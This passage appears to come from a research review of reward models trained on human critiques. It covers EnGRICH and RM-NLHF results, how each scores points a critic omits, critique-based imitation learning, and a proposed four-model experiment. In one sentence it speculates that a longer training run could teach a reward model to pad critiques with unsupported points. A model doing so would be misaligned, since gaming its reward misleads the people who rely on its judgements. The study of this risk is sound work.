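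The training data were 12,000 HelpSteer3 pairs with human critiques and 48,000 pairs with preferences only. A larger language model first converted the critiques into reference rubrics, and the rubric generator learned to write similar ones. The generator then trained on both sets and received a higher reward when its rubrics ranked critiques with correct verdicts above those with wrong ones.

Li and colleagues compared several training methods on the same two base models. The table shows average accuracy across seven benchmarks covering general assistance, mathematics, code, safety and creative writing.

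| Training method | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 62.9% | 63.1% |
| Imitating human critiques | 61.4% | 65.2% |
| Reward for correct verdicts | 65.9% | 67.4% |
| RM-NLHF | 66.3% | 67.2% |
| EnGRICH | 69.2% | 70.3% |

EnGRICH gained about 3 points over training on verdicts alone. RM-NLHF made almost no difference in this comparison, which weakens the case that similarity to human critiques is useful in itself. On both base models, imitating the critiques directly did worse than training on verdicts.

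The human critiques accounted for only part of EnGRICH's gain. On Gemma3-12B, freezing the rubric generator after it had learned from the human critiques reduced the average to 66.7 per cent, slightly below the 67.4 per cent from training on verdicts alone. Using the rubrics only on the 12,000 pairs with critiques also gave 67.4 per cent. EnGRICH achieved its full gain only when the generator kept learning from preferences and its rubrics covered all the pairs.

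There is still evidence that the critiques mattered. When Li and colleagues kept all 60,000 preferences fixed, accuracy rose as they increased the number of critiques from none to 12,000. Some of that improvement may come from the knowledge of the larger model that wrote the reference rubrics.

A language model trained with EnGRICH also improved. Its score on a test of following precise instructions rose from 84.8 to 87.1 per cent, whereas training with the verdict-only reward model lowered the score to 83.7 per cent.

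### Points the human left out

RM-NLHF and EnGRICH differ in how they treat what a human critic leaves out. RM-NLHF scores a generated critique by the fraction of its core arguments that match the human's, so each core argument the human left out lowers the score. If the human found a fatal error, such as a serious factual mistake, the scoring instructions count that error as the human's only argument, and any other core argument in the generated critique is unmatched.

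EnGRICH's formula has no term for extra points. The verifier checks only the points in the rubric. During training, the generator produces that rubric, so the rubric can include points that no human mentioned.

The table shows the scores of a generated critique that covers everything in the human critique and adds valid core arguments. For EnGRICH, the rubric is assumed to contain the same points as the human critique.

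| Extra arguments | RM-NLHF, human gave two arguments | RM-NLHF, human found a fatal error | EnGRICH |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.50 (no bonus) | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.57 | 0.40 (no bonus) | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.50 (no bonus) | 0.33 (no bonus) | 1.00 |

In RM-NLHF, a reward model can include a few criticisms that the human didn't make and still earn its bonus, because the bonus depends only on whether the score is above 0.5. It can include the fewest when there is a fatal error, which is also when human critics are most likely to leave out lesser faults. A reward model that correctly reports a factual error, a harsh tone and poor organisation could lose its bonus because the human stopped after noting the factual error.

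EnGRICH in effect treats silence as missing data. Its better results are weak evidence that silence is unreliable, because the two methods differ in many other ways and no experiment changed only the treatment of silence. EnGRICH's formula also does not discourage padding. Its critiques were about as long as those from the other methods, but a longer training run could teach the reward model to add unsupported points. One of the measures Li and colleagues used to evaluate the finished critiques does penalise extra points.

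### Language critiques and scalar signals in control tasks

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Critique Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, tested whether critiques can teach more than single numbers in simulated tasks such as parking a car or pushing blocks. Each critique covers progress, the quality of the current action and the direction in which to correct it. A language model learns to predict these critiques from the situation and the action. It then trains the agent to choose actions for which the critique of an expert's action would be as likely as it is for the expert's own action:

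$$\mathcal{L} = \max\big(0,\; \ell_{\text{agent}} - \ell_{\text{expert}}\big)$$

Here $\ell$ is the negative log-probability of the expert's critique given an action. The agent's loss is zero when its action makes the critique at least as probable as the expert's action does.

Across eight tasks, the method outperformed earlier ones that rely on rewards, confidence scores or other scalar signals. However, Yang and colleagues wrote a program to generate the critiques, and it computed useful features for each task, such as the distance to an object. Some of the advantage could come from those features rather than from language. Every critique also covered all three topics, so the agent never had to interpret a missing comment.

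### An experiment on four ways of using critiques

None of these systems fits a censored likelihood to written critiques. MAVRL fits one to other feedback, while RM-NLHF and EnGRICH use critiques in other ways. TACIT-SWITCH applied an interval likelihood to a language model's marks. Comparative language feedback for robots used the direction of people's remarks but did not use them to set a limit. A direct test would need critiques and ratings of the same outputs, and researchers would have to plant faults in those outputs.

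A developer could start with 6,000 student essays and write two sets of comments on each, one harsher than the other. The developer would add a serious factual error to a random half of these sets and check tone the same way as in the crowding-out test. Half of the essays would be used for training. Each set of comments on those essays would get two free-text critiques (12,000 in total, as in EnGRICH), and the two sets on each essay would be compared.

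The developer would then train four reward models from the same pretrained model, using the same comparisons and extracted remarks. All four would use the same formula to turn estimated attributes into a total reward, so they would differ only in what they learned from the critiques.

| Reward model | What it learns from "too harsh" | What it learns from silence about harshness |
|---|---|---|
| Preference-only | nothing | nothing |
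| Direction-only | the output should be milder | nothing |
| Censored | harshness is above the critic's limit | harshness is within the critic's limits |
| Choice-based | softening the tone gains more than acting on other remarks | another remark, or none, seemed more worthwhile |

The censored model needs estimates of the critics' limits, which the developer could get from anchoring vignettes. The preference-only model needs a second version trained on extra comparisons that take as much annotator time as the critiques. Otherwise, the critiques might appear useful only because they added data.

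The models would be tested on predicting which output in each held-out pair receives the higher average rating. The ratings would come from people who had written no critiques, because writing a critique can change a person's rating. Some raters should be told about the planted errors beforehand, since crowdworkers often overlook factual mistakes. If two models' predictions differ on 15 per cent of pairs, the developer needs about 2,900 pairs to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 2-percentage-point difference in accuracy. The 3,000 held-out essays would be just enough.

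If critics respond to limits, the censored model should beat the direction-only model whether or not the outputs contain errors. If they respond to salience, the censored model's advantage should shrink or reverse in pairs where only one output has an error, because critics who write about the error make that output look gentler. The choice-based model should then do better, provided it describes the competition between faults correctly. If the preference-only model with extra comparisons does best, the developer has little reason to collect critiques for this purpose.

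The censored model's harshness estimates would also show whether crowding-out is as strong as in the softmax example or closer in size to the much smaller drops in the visual search experiments. If the effect is that small, the censored model could still be useful, especially with comparisons to correct it.

As a control, the developer could randomly swap critiques between outputs with similar ratings and retrain the model. If it did equally well with the wrong critiques, it would not be learning from their content.

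A cheaper pilot could use existing data. HelpSteer3's feedback on single outputs opens with an overall verdict on helpfulness, so it combines a coarse rating with a free-text critique. Preferences are also available for largely the same pairs. The pilot would lack planted errors and independent ratings. It would probably also make silence look more informative than it usually is, because annotators who write up to 250 words leave out less than a user who types one sentence.
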